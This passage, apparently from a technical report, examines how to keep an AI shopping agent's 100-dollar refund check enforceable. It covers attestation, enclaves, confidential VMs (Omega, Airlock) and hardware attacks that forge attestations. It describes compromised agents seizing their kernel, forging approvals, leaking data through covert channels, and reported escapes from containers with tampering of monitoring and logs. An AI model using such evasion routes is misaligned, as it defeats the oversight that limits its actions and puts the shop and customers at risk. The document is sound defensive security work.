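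Finally, a correct decision can become outdated before the action takes effect. He and Yu's broker refreshes its list of revocations every five seconds, and in their tests a revocation took up to 5.2 seconds to stop all requests. A temporary AWS credential lasts at least 15 minutes after the broker obtains it. The broker may also read an outdated state, because cloud services take time to report changes. Once a gate has released a refund, it can't recall the payment. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes another gateway design, notes that preventing duplicate effects may require help from the receiving service. The payment company could help by recognising a repeated request and paying it only once.

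### Which adversaries an external check withstands

The answers below assume that the shop has met both conditions and that the gate reads the amount and applies the 100-dollar rule itself.

| Adversary | Does the external check withstand it? |
|---|---|
| Steered model | Yes, for anything the policy refuses |
| Hostile tool code | Yes, because it can reach neither the check nor the key |
| System intruder | Yes, if the check, the key and the network rules are all outside the agent's operating system |
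| Host operator | No |
| Dishonest developer | No |
| Physical attacker | No, if the attacker can reach the machine that runs the check |

Compared with an in-process hook, an external check mainly adds protection against hostile tool code. The malicious package can still request any refund the policy permits, so it might issue many 80-dollar refunds, but it can't issue a 240-dollar refund without approval.

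The gain is less clear-cut against a system intruder, who has administrator rights on the agent's machine. The intruder can remove kernel rules like Khan's because that machine's kernel enforces them. The credential condition still holds if the broker runs on another machine, but if the broker runs on the agent's machine, the intruder can read the key from its memory.

Moving the check doesn't help against the host operator if one cloud company runs both machines, because an employee who could copy the key from the agent's memory could also copy it from the broker's. Running the broker on the shop's own computer or with a second cloud company would protect the key from the agent's host, but the shop would then have to trust whoever operates the broker's machine. He and Yu list the integrity of the broker's environment among their assumptions.

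A dishonest developer is in an even better position, because the shop chooses the policy and owns the payment account. Even if an inspector confirmed that the shop had installed the broker, loaded the 100-dollar rule and cancelled the old keys, the shop could later ask the payment company for another key.

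## What does a hardware attestation prove about a check?

A distant customer can't tell whether the shop has installed the check it advertises. The shop may legitimately refuse to let outsiders inspect its machine, because the agent's instructions can be a trade secret. Remote attestation gives outsiders evidence about the software without such an inspection.

### A program that reports its own hash

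If an agent computes and publishes a hash of its own code, the hash is no evidence that the code contains the check. Changing even one character of the code changes its hash, so a customer could compare the published value with the hash of a version known to contain the check. But a dishonest shop could remove the check and add a line that prints the expected hash, and the customer would receive the same string.

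This limit applies to the system in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), which is meant for agents that work across organizations. Before an agent acts, the system compares the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions. In a simulation with five models, these comparisons raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% for swapped models and from 27% to 100% for replaced system prompts. But the simulation made the comparisons in the agent's own process. In the released software package, the calling agent's host produces the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the system can't detect false reports from a compromised host. The system can therefore detect an employee's edit to a prompt on an honest company's machine, but it can't detect when a company lies about its own agent.

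McCann proposes a record that one organization can send another to show that it ran a certified module under the right restrictions. The environment that runs the module signs the record with its own key. The signature helps only if the operator of that environment can't misuse the key. On an ordinary server, the operator can read the key and sign a record of something that never happened.

Something outside the shop's control therefore has to take the measurement and hold the key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of attestation. In this model, each layer measures the next one before starting it, so software normally doesn't vouch for itself. For example, read-only code built into a machine measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures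 the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the lowest layer, so the manufacturer usually has to vouch for it.

### How a customer checks an enclave

A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated environment also called an enclave, can take the measurement and protect the key. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the processor encrypts the TEE's memory so that the operating system and hypervisor can't read it. The TEE also keeps the measurement, a hash of the code and configuration loaded into it. Intel, AMD and Arm have all designed TEEs. AWS offers its own version, Nitro Enclaves, in which AWS's hypervisor measures the code.

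Suppose the shop moves its refund program, including the check, into a Nitro enclave. Following AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* and AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, a customer's software could verify the program like this:

1. The shop publishes the program's source code. AWS's build tool turns the program into an image file and prints the expected measurements, with separate hashes for the whole image, the kernel and the application.
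2. The shop starts the enclave, and the hypervisor records the measurements of the image that it loads.
3. The customer's software sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The program in the enclave passes the nonce to the hypervisor and requests an attestation document. The hypervisor returns a signed document with the measurements, the time, the nonce and, optionally, some data chosen by the program.
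5. The customer's software verifies the signature and the chain of certificates that connects the signing key to a root certificate published by AWS.
6. It compares the measurements with the expected ones, and the nonce with the one it sent.

The nonce prevents the shop from reusing a document it saved from an earlier, unmodified enclave. If the shop starts the enclave in debug mode, all the measurements in the document are zeros and the comparison fails.

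Birkholz and colleagues give names to the roles in such an exchange:

| Role | What it does | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own software | The enclave, with the hypervisor that measures it |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester measures and signs correctly | AWS |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever builds the image from the source code |
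| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements | The customer's software, or a service that the customer trusts |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The customer |

If the customer copies the expected measurements from the shop's website, a match shows only that the enclave contains whatever program the shop hashed. To confirm that the program matches the published source, the customer, or somebody the customer trusts, has to build the image from that source and get the same values. This requires a build process that gives identical output every time.

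### Four links from the signature to the check

To conclude that the check governed a particular refund, the customer needs four statements to be true:

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Genuine hardware signed this document | The signature and the certificate chain |
| That hardware loaded this code | The measurement |
| This code always runs the check before a refund | Analysis of the code |
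| This refund, or this answer, came from that code | Data or a credential that the code ties to the attestation |

Attestation supports claims about the signature and the loaded code, as long as nobody can forge the signature. With Nitro Enclaves, "genuine hardware" includes AWS's hypervisor, so the customer must also trust AWS.

Attestation doesn't show that the code always runs the check, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does. If the shop's image contains the goodwill function, the enclave will produce a valid document with the expected measurements, and the function will pay customers without running the check. Only analyzing the code can rule this out.

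The measurement does make such an analysis more useful. If the image contains the framework, packages, interpreter and kernel, one measurement can confirm all their versions. An analyst then knows that the shop is running the code they studied, though that code could still have an undiscovered bug.

Outsiders can't do this analysis if the shop keeps its code private. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes replacing the expected hash with a certificate from an audit. In one example, a Linux server records the hash of a private script, and a security chip signs a summary of the record. The certificate confirms that the script with that hash has certain properties, so an outsider can rely on them without reading the script. The outsider still depends on the audit having examined the right property, which for the shop would be whether every refund passes the check.

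Whether an attestation document connects a particular answer to the code also depends on what the program puts in the document's optional data. The hypervisor signs that data without checking whether it is true. If the program includes a hash of each answer, anyone can read the source to confirm that the hash always comes from the real answer. Otherwise, the shop could run the attested code in an enclave, send customers the enclave's attestation documents, and handle their refunds on another machine.

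Another method is to attest the encrypted connection, so that the customer knows which code is at the other end. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) explains that this ties a session to the machine's state, while a signed hash of a result ties only that result to the machine's state. A system can use both methods.

### Releasing the payment key only to approved code

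Attestation enforces an authorization check when something the agent needs, such as the payment key, is available only to code with the right measurement. The attestation document alone doesn't stop a refund, because the shop can run any code it likes if the customer never verifies the document or verifies it after the money has gone.

AWS supports this in its Key Management Service, which stores encryption keys and uses them on behalf of authorized programs. The shop could set it up as follows:

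1. The shop encrypts the payment key so that only the key service can unlock it.
2. It writes a policy that allows unlocking only for an enclave with the approved measurements.
3. When the enclave starts, the program inside generates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the key service an attestation document that contains the public key.
4. The key service verifies the document and compares its measurements with the policy. It refuses any request that comes without a document.
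5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the payment key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the private key inside the enclave can decrypt the reply.

If someone removes the check from the program, the measurement changes and the key service does not unlock the payment key. The altered agent therefore can't pay customers, although it can still talk to them.

Key release is therefore one way to meet the credential condition, because only code with the approved measurement can obtain the payment key. Someone still has to analyse that code to confirm that it never reveals the key and uses it only after an "allow" for the same refund.

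According to AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*, which covers a related feature for ordinary virtual machines, the key service doesn't use the nonce. Even so, an attacker who sends an old attestation document gets back a payment key encrypted for the old enclave, and can't decrypt it without that enclave's private key.

The shop has to choose carefully which measurements the policy requires. If the policy requires a specific image hash, somebody has to approve each new version, because every software update changes the hash. To avoid this, AWS also lets a policy accept any image signed with a particular certificate. But if the shop holds the signing key, it can sign an image that lacks the check and still get the payment key.

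For the same reason, key release protects the shop much better than it protects the customer. A malicious package outside the enclave can't obtain the key. But the shop had the payment key before encrypting it and may have kept a copy. The shop also controls the key's policy, and AWS warns that the default policy gives the key owner's account full access, including permission to decrypt.

A dishonest shop would find it harder to cheat if the payment company checked the attestation itself and accepted refunds only from approved code. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use in power grids and chemical plants, where equipment could accept commands only from devices that pass attestation. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by making permission to call a remote tool depend partly on an appraisal of the calling software. In ten repetitions, the full system blocked all six kinds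 of misuse tested, while ordinary access tokens blocked none. Most of those attacks involved using the wrong tool, repeating a step or changing the order of steps, so they mainly tested the checks on individual calls and provide little evidence about how much the software appraisal contributed.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for users who can't tell whether an agent's developer runs the advertised safety check. A guardrail here is code that restricts an agent's tool calls or judges its answers, so the shop's 100-dollar check would count as one. The developer wants to prove that the guardrail ran without revealing the agent.

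The system therefore splits the software into a public wrapper *f* and a private agent *A*. The wrapper contains the guardrail *g* and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including tool calls.

1. The TEE loads the wrapper and measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent. Because this happens after the measurement, the agent's instructions don't affect the hash and remain secret.
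3. A user sends an input *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response *r*.
4. The wrapper computes a commitment, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and requests an attestation document that contains *d* and the measurement.
5. The user verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the hash of the published wrapper, and recomputes Hash(*x*, *r*).

Anyone can read the wrapper's source to confirm that it applies the guardrail before computing *d*. The commitment also prevents the developer from changing the answer afterwards or presenting it as a reply to a different question.

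Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw agents on Nitro Enclaves. The enclave's startup script isolates it from the network except through proxies. The script also starts a local server, which runs the guardrail and is OpenClaw's only connection to a language model. In this version, the agent requests attestations itself, and the commitment covers only the response. So a user can confirm that the guarded agent produced the words "No, that is too risky", but not which question it was answering.

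To simulate tampering, the researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification detected every change. This shows that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but no test involved an agent trying to get around the guardrail inside an unaltered wrapper.

The enclave added 25 to 38% to the running times:

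| Operation | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guardrail (Llama Guard 3) | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent's response in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact-checking guardrail (Loki) | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's response in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing an attestation took about 100 milliseconds more, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. The enclave's server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw, mainly because the enclave has to keep its whole runtime in memory. The ratio is high because the ordinary server is so cheap, at about 8 dollars a month. The enclave's server costs about 140 dollars a month, which many businesses could afford.

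Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof that the guardrail ran as proof that the agent is safe. In their tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe content, and 59% of the content it flagged was unsafe. A dishonest developer can also test outputs against the published guardrail until a harmful answer gets through, then present that answer with a valid proof.

Llama Guard also ran on an outside company's servers during these tests. The attestation can show that the wrapper sent the text to that company and used the reply, but not which model produced the reply. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the right company, but the user must decide whether to trust that company. The shop's check avoids this problem because it only compares a number with 100 and looks up an approval. The comparison can run entirely inside the enclave, although the approval records still have to come from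 a trustworthy source.

The private agent creates a more serious problem, because it runs inside the enclave and the measurement doesn't cover it. If it can run commands there, it might replace the guardrail or request an attestation for an answer the guardrail never examined. The attestation would still look valid, because the measurement covers only the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts and other non-executable material as the private part. That would suit the refund agent, but a coding agent would have to run its commands outside the enclave or in a sandbox that separates them from the guardrail.

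### What can change after loading

The measurement describes the code as it was when loaded. A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the hash inside the document may be weeks old. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier using a nonce can't tell how much earlier the machine collected the information.

Some changes after loading don't affect the authorization check. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a TEE will run an agent hijacked by hidden instructions, and every cryptographic check will still succeed. This is a good reason not to treat attestation as proof of an agent's intentions. But hidden instructions change only what the model requests, and the measured authorization check still runs on each request.

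A bug in the measured code is more dangerous. Suppose a specially formed message corrupts the refund program's memory and makes it jump straight to the payment function. The program loaded correctly, so a fresh attestation shows the approved measurement, and the program already has the payment key.

*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents ARA, a system meant to extend the chain of trust past this point. Phones can already attest an app around the time it starts, through services such as Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity. ARA adds a protected area inside the app's own process. It uses a new feature of Arm processors that assigns each page of memory to a domain and keeps the current permissions for every domain in a register. The process can switch permissions with a single instruction, without calling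 the operating system.

1. The phone's attestation service measures ARA's loader, which is the first code to run in the process.
2. The loader verifies the code for the protected area, and that code then verifies the app.
3. ARA removes any instruction in the app that could change the permission register. It also installs a filter that sends dangerous system calls, such as requests to change memory permissions, to ARA for review.
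4. The app starts. It can't read or change the protected area, and can call it only through one fixed entry point.
5. A remote server verifies the attestation and sends ARA a secret, which ARA can use without showing it to the app.

The shop could put its check and payment key in such an area and leave the agent's tools outside. A malicious package in the same process could then ask for a refund but couldn't read the key or replace the check. This would remove the main weakness of an in-process hook.

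ARA can also record the path a program takes as it runs. The compiler adds a call to ARA wherever the program's next step isn't fixed in advance, and ARA logs each destination in a buffer *B* in protected memory. When *B* is full, ARA updates a running hash *H* to Hash(*H*, *B*). On request, it signs a report for the remote server. For the shop, such a report could show that a run reached the payment function without passing through the check.

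A report of this kind is evidence about one run, and it may arrive after the payment. The log contains the destinations of jumps but no data, so it would look the same if an attacker changed an approved 80 dollars to 800 without changing the path. With a Python agent, the log would show the interpreter's jumps, and the server would have to work out from them what the Python code did. *TrustMee* (2026) shows that one verification system can handle both control-flow evidence and ordinary attestations from Intel and AMD processors.

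Keeping the log inside the process makes frequent recording much faster. On eight benchmark programs, ARA was about 30 to 55 times faster than sending each step to a separate process. A Python interpreter benchmark took 1.1 seconds with ARA and 55.5 seconds with the separate process. In another test, ARA held the key for decrypting a ten-minute video and added 0.13 seconds, while separate processes added 8 to 12 times as much. No commercial device has the Arm feature yet, so Joia Neto and colleagues used an emulator, and they estimated the new instruction's overhead by substituting a similar one on an existing Arm processor.

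The security argument for ARA assumes that ARA's own code is correct and that the operating system kernel remains trustworthy after passing attestation. ARA could therefore protect the shop's check from a malicious package, but not from an intruder who takes control of the kernel.

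## Can the check survive if the agent's whole machine is compromised?

ARA, the protected area that Joia Neto and colleagues built inside an app's process, fails if an intruder takes control of the operating system's kernel. The agent itself could be that intruder, because a coding agent routinely runs commands on its machine, and one exploitable kernel bug could give it control of everything there. He and Yu's broker would still work if it ran on another machine, but the shop would have to trust whoever operates that machine. A stronger design would keep the 100-dollar check working even if the agent controlled its own operating system and the host were hostile too.

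### Three places to put the supervisor

How well OpenShell's supervisor, which checks requests and holds the keys, survives such an attack depends on what separates it from the agent.

In the first placement, software on the host separates them. OpenShell normally works this way, and so does *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that treats the agent's model, tools and processes as one untrusted unit. The unit can affect the outside world only through a few channels for files, network traffic and control, so the monitor can check a payment without determining whether it came from a tool call or a script. The monitor holds each effect until it approves the release. But the design assumes that the host is trustworthy and that its isolation software has no exploitable bugs. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) report that agents have already escaped from containers and virtual machines,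 and that some disabled monitoring or tampered with logs.

In the second placement, the agent and the supervisor share one confidential VM, a virtual machine that a TEE protects from its host. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) illustrates the single-agent case this way, with the agent, its memory, its credentials and the policy checks inside one attested boundary. The host's operator can no longer read the payment key. But by default, the processor doesn't isolate parts of the VM from each other. The agent and the supervisor run under one kernel, which can read and change the memory of both. An agent that takes over the kernel can therefore copy the key or rewrite the check, and a fresh attestation could still show the original measurement.

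In the third placement, the agent and the supervisor each run in their own confidential VM, so neither the agent's kernel nor the host can read or change the supervisor's memory.

| Attacker | Host software separates them | Both in one confidential VM | One confidential VM each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that controls its own kernel | The check survives only if the supervisor has a separate kernel and the host's isolation holds | The check fails, unless something divides the VM internally | The check survives if the supervising VM handles hostile requests correctly |
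| Host operator | The check fails | The check survives | The check survives |
| Both together | The check fails | The check fails, with the same exception | The check survives, but the two can still exchange some data |

### Omega divides one VM by privilege level

Sharing one VM among agents saves time and memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports that a confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start and that a server with AMD's version of the technology can run only about 500 at once. The paper's system, Omega, therefore puts many agents in one VM and uses a feature of AMD processors to divide it into privilege levels.

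A small trusted monitor runs at level 0, the most powerful. The platform and the orchestrator, which enforces the policies, run at level 1, and the agents run at level 2. The processor records which levels may use each page of memory, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox still can't read or change the orchestrator. Agents have no direct network access and must ask the orchestrator to make each tool call. The shop could write a policy that allows refunds up to 100 dollars and requires a person to approve larger ones. Omega can also limit how many times an agent calls a function, which would prevent the agent from paying the 240 dollars as three refunds of 80.

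Repeating a full attestation for every task would be slow, so Omega separates the parts that rarely change from those that always do:

1. The hardware measures the monitor, which then measures the firmware and the platform as they load. The platform also verifies the graphics processor that runs the model.
2. The user sends a nonce and receives a signed report that also covers the graphics processor's report and a public key. The user's software uses that key to set up an encrypted connection.
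3. When an application first runs, Omega measures its code, model and policy and stores the results.
4. After each task, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements in a new report.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while the input and output took about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega system with the right configuration produced the result, and no attacker learned the request or the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are sound, and it doesn't cover whether an agent can break out of level 2.

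In tests of five kinds of attack on a live model, 90% to 100% of attempts succeeded without a policy, and none did with one. In one kind, hidden text adds $1,000 to a transfer and the policy asks the user to confirm, so the result assumes that the user notices the wrong amount. The model made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks without an attack and 71% under attack. The policy raised the rate under attack to 81%, because the model could sometimes adapt after a refusal.

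These results concern a steered model and provide no evidence about an agent that controls the kernel, because the prototype Bodea and colleagues tested had neither the privilege levels nor the measured start-up. The researchers estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's running time, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Size is more of a concern, because the platform at level 1 uses Linux and the orchestrator is a Python program, which makes the trusted part much larger than Anderson would have wanted.

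### Closing the agent's other exits

Giving the supervisor its own VM protects its memory, but doesn't force the agent to go through the supervisor. Even a confidential VM normally gets its network and disk from the host through shared memory, so a hostile agent could send its requests straight to the host. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), earlier work by some of the Airlock researchers, put the agent, the model and outside applications in separate confidential VMs so that their owners couldn't copy one another's trade secrets. It was not designed to contain a malicious agent.

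AgenTEE and Airlock both use Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), the confidential VM feature of Arm processors. The host still allocates memory and schedules VMs, but trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor controls access to each VM's memory. According to the AgenTEE paper, this firmware has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with 300,000 for the hypervisor that the VM no longer has to trust. *CAEC* (2025) extended the firmware so that two confidential VMs can share memory that the host can't read.

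Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, then added rules about which VMs may share memory at all. Their system, MICA, works like this:

1. Each VM starts normally, with the host's help.
2. It gives the firmware a policy that lists the VMs it may communicate with, the memory they will share, and the kinds of call it may make to the host.
3. The firmware compares this policy with those of the other VMs. If they conflict, it shuts down the VM that submitted the new policy.
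4. If they agree, the firmware opens the listed channels and removes any other shared memory. Nobody can change the policy afterwards.
5. On request, the firmware produces a signed report that covers every connected VM and its policy.

In one of MICA's test cases, the agent's VM can communicate only with a gateway VM, and only the gateway can reach the network. Firmware enforces this route condition, so an outsider verifying the report has to analyse the gateway's code but not the agent's. Al Sadi and colleagues also translate policies into Alloy, a language for modelling systems, to check whether a configuration leaves any path from a given VM to the host. On their prototype, MICA added 2 to 4% to start-up time. Loading a policy took about 1.5 seconds, and a joint report on two VMs took about a quarter of a second.

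### How Airlock pairs the agent with a supervisor

Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft released in November 2026, uses these rules to contain hostile agents. It puts the agent, its tools and its subagents in one confidential VM, and OpenShell's supervisor, the policies and the real credentials in a second. Existing agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw can run unmodified in the first VM.

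The agent's VM has only two memory-backed channels to the outside, a socket device for network connections and a file system. Both have a driver in the agent's kernel, but the supervising VM opens the connections and reads or writes the files. The agent's VM doesn't have its own disk.

Each VM's policy identifies the other by a hash of its initial state, and both policies forbid the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host. The firmware verifies the hashes, gives the two VMs exclusive use of a block of memory, and removes the memory that the agent's VM had shared with the host during start-up. In Airlock, the VMs notify each other through the firmware when data is waiting, so the host can't forge these signals. The supervising VM's attestation covers its own software, the identity of the agent's VM, the exclusive channel and the ban on sharing with the host.

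The supervising VM checks each file request against a list of permitted paths, but this protection seems somewhat weaker than the network policy if the agent controls its kernel. Airlock can give different users inside the agent's VM different file permissions, but it relies on that VM's kernel to report which user made a request. A hostile kernel could attribute the agent's request to the administrator and gain the administrator's access. The shop should therefore keep any file the agent must never touch out of the folder the supervising VM shares.

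### A refund through Airlock

To use Airlock, the shop would put the payment key and the approval records in the supervising VM and give the agent a fake key. The standard rules that Abdollahi and colleagues describe cover a request's destination and its HTTP method, so the shop would also have to add its 100-dollar check to the supervisor. When the customer asks for 240 dollars back on the lamp, the request goes as follows:

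1. The model returns a tool call, and the refund function tries to connect to the payment company. A small program in the agent's VM, called the broker, intercepts the attempt and forwards it through the socket device.
2. The supervisor confirms that the policy permits connections to the payment company.
3. The shop's check reads the amount and looks for an approval. If there is none, the refund stops here.
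4. If the manager has approved the refund, the supervisor records the new connection in an external ledger and waits for confirmation.
5. The supervisor opens the connection, replaces the fake key with the real one and sends the request.

An agent that has taken over its kernel and disabled the broker can write anything to the socket device, including a request for 240 dollars with a forged approval attached. The supervisor treats everything from that device as untrusted, so it still checks the request against its own approval records and refuses it. The agent can search all the memory in its VM but will find only the fake key. It has no network card and can't pass the request to the host through shared memory.

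The key could still leak to the agent if the payment company included it in an error message and the supervisor passed that message back. Abdollahi and colleagues recommend credentials that don't work for anyone who merely copies them.

### Records that outlast the supervisor

Airlock also keeps evidence in case an intruder later takes over the supervising VM. A service there records the policies it loads, the decisions about files, and the connections the agent opens. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records without breaking the chain. By default, the service sends a batch every two seconds to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. A new HTTPS connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger.

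The ledger accepts entries only from the holder of a particular signing key, but a valid signature doesn't show what software used the key. The first record is therefore the supervising VM's attestation, which includes a hash of the key's certificate and an identifier for the current start-up. If someone copied this attestation to the beginning of a forged chain, either the key or the identifier wouldn't match. A website could use the chain to verify that a booking request came from an agent confined under a known policy.

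An intruder who takes over the supervising VM gets the payment key and can turn off the checks. The intruder can't rewrite the earlier history, but can hide at most the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. Records written after the takeover are worthless as evidence. Some earlier details may also be missing from the ledger, because each entry holds only 8 kilobytes. If a batch of records doesn't fit, the ledger keeps only a count of the rest, and the intruder could delete the originals.

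The standard records describe connections, not the requests inside them. The shop's ledger would show that the agent contacted the payment company, but not that it requested a 240-dollar refund. To have evidence about individual refunds, the shop would also need to record the decisions of its own check.

### What Airlock trusts and what it leaves out

Airlock's threat model assumes an unusually strong attacker, who may control the agent from the start and run any code in its VM, including in the kernel. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be malicious and may work with the agent.

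In return, Airlock trusts the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervising VM, including its kernel. It also relies on the user to choose a sensible policy and on the verifier to have the expected measurements. Its guarantees don't cover physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, or denial of service, so the host can still stop the shop from issuing any refunds. Stored data needs separate protection, because the host could otherwise replace the disk's contents with an older copy.

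The most demanding assumption is that the supervising VM handles hostile requests correctly, because a compromised agent can send it any sequence of bytes. A bug in the code that receives those bytes could give the agent control of the supervisor. The code that receives file requests is 2,201 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. But by default, the supervising VM's Linux kernel processes the socket traffic, so an exploitable bug there could defeat the whole design. The agent still has much less to attack than if it shared a kernel with the supervisor, because it can reach only the two devices and the firmware's interface.

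Abdollahi and colleagues support these guarantees by reasoning from the design, and report no formal proof or attempts to break out of the agent's VM. Their argument that mediation survives a compromise of the agent's kernel is convincing if the trusted parts work as described, but nobody has yet shown how hard those parts are to attack.

A hostile agent and host can still exchange data. The agent's VM has to contact the host when it uses certain emulated device registers, and it could encode a message in the values or timing of these contacts. They could also communicate through their effects on shared hardware, such as the processor's caches. They couldn't issue a refund this way, because neither has the payment key, but the agent could leak a customer's address.

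Airlock also doesn't check whether a permitted action is wise, so the supervisor will attach the real key to every 80-dollar refund that a compromised agent requests, unless the policy limits how many refunds it can request.

### Performance on an emulated processor

Abdollahi and colleagues ran complete agent tasks on Airlock and on OpenShell inside a single confidential VM. They also tested Airlock's parts separately, comparing its signals with signals sent through the host, its socket device with communication between two programs inside one VM, and its file system with direct disk access.

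| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two VMs (median) | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and reply (median) | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply (median) | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Bulk transfer through a socket | Two programs in the same VM | 51 to 70% lower throughput |
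| Small file writes, each saved to disk at once | Direct disk access | 35% lower throughput |
| Complete agent task (mean) | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the ledger |

Other file operations were at most 14% slower. The slow bulk transfers had little effect on total task time, because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The task times come from 12 tasks with six runs each, and the number of steps the agent took varied between runs. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, mostly because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Local work, which excludes the model and remote services, took 33% longer. When the ledger was on, it delayed each new HTTPS connection by about a quarter of a second, and a typical task opened about 15 connections.

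No commercial processor with Arm CCA was available when the researchers built the prototype. They measured speed on a board without CCA, using software in place of the protected part of the processor, and tested the prototype's functions separately in an emulator. The timings are therefore approximate, and no test involved the hardware barrier that is supposed to contain the agent.

Processors with Arm CCA are on the way. Microsoft lists it among the features of its Cobalt 200 server chip, and a request in Ubuntu's bug tracker proposes kernel changes to support it on NVIDIA's Vera, with testing by NVIDIA. Airlock also needs the modified firmware, which a company can't install itself on rented servers. A version of Airlock for Intel and AMD processors would need the manufacturers' cooperation, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect AMD's design to be harder to adapt.

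## How far can the hardware's word be trusted?

Airlock's guarantees do not cover physical attacks or flaws in the processor or its firmware. Since late 2025, researchers have demonstrated both on commercial servers, in one case with parts that cost less than 240 dollars.

An analysis of the agent's code is as reliable as before, but a customer can no longer be sure that a valid attestation came from genuine hardware, identifies the code actually running, or belongs to the machine that responds.

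### Stolen signing keys

The 2025 attacks Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory modules and the rest of the machine. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Battering RAM and WireTap broke SGX, Intel's enclave technology, on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap to servers with the newer DDR5 memory.

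*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail largely to how these processors encrypt memory. Under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker who can observe or redirect memory traffic can exploit this repetition without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte for the server version.

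In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report about any software on any computer, even one without a TEE.

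The stolen key also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors, which many AI services use to run their models. Chuang and colleagues ran the workload without any protection and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. They paired it with a forged Intel attestation, so the verifier couldn't tell that the two described different machines. On recent AMD servers, they also extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential VM, despite a feature AMD had added to prevent similar attacks.

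A dishonest shop could use a stolen Intel key to forge reports for an agent on an ordinary server. The customer's software would find a valid signature, the right nonce and the expected measurement, although the agent might not contain the 100-dollar check. A payment company that released money only to attested code would be fooled in the same way. The dishonest developer gains most, because the developer needs to open only one machine to forge reports about all the others. The Nitro enclave in the earlier example doesn't use Intel's or AMD's attestation keys, but its users already have to trust AWS.

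### Genuine signatures on false measurements

An attacker can also forge a report without stealing a key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer whose parts cost 159 dollars, excluding labour and development. It runs at the memory's full speed and takes only minutes to install. After that one visit, the attack needs only software, though the attacker must also control the host's system software and start-up firmware.

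DDRop makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The encryption keeps the data secret but doesn't show whether it is current. On TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs, an attacker can start a VM with any software and give it the measurement of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then issues a valid attestation report with the false measurement. In TDX's default mode, the attacker can also read the memory of another user's VM. A stronger mode prevents the attacker from reading that memory but not from forging the measurement. DDRop also interferes with protected VMs on AMD servers, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestations only for Intel.

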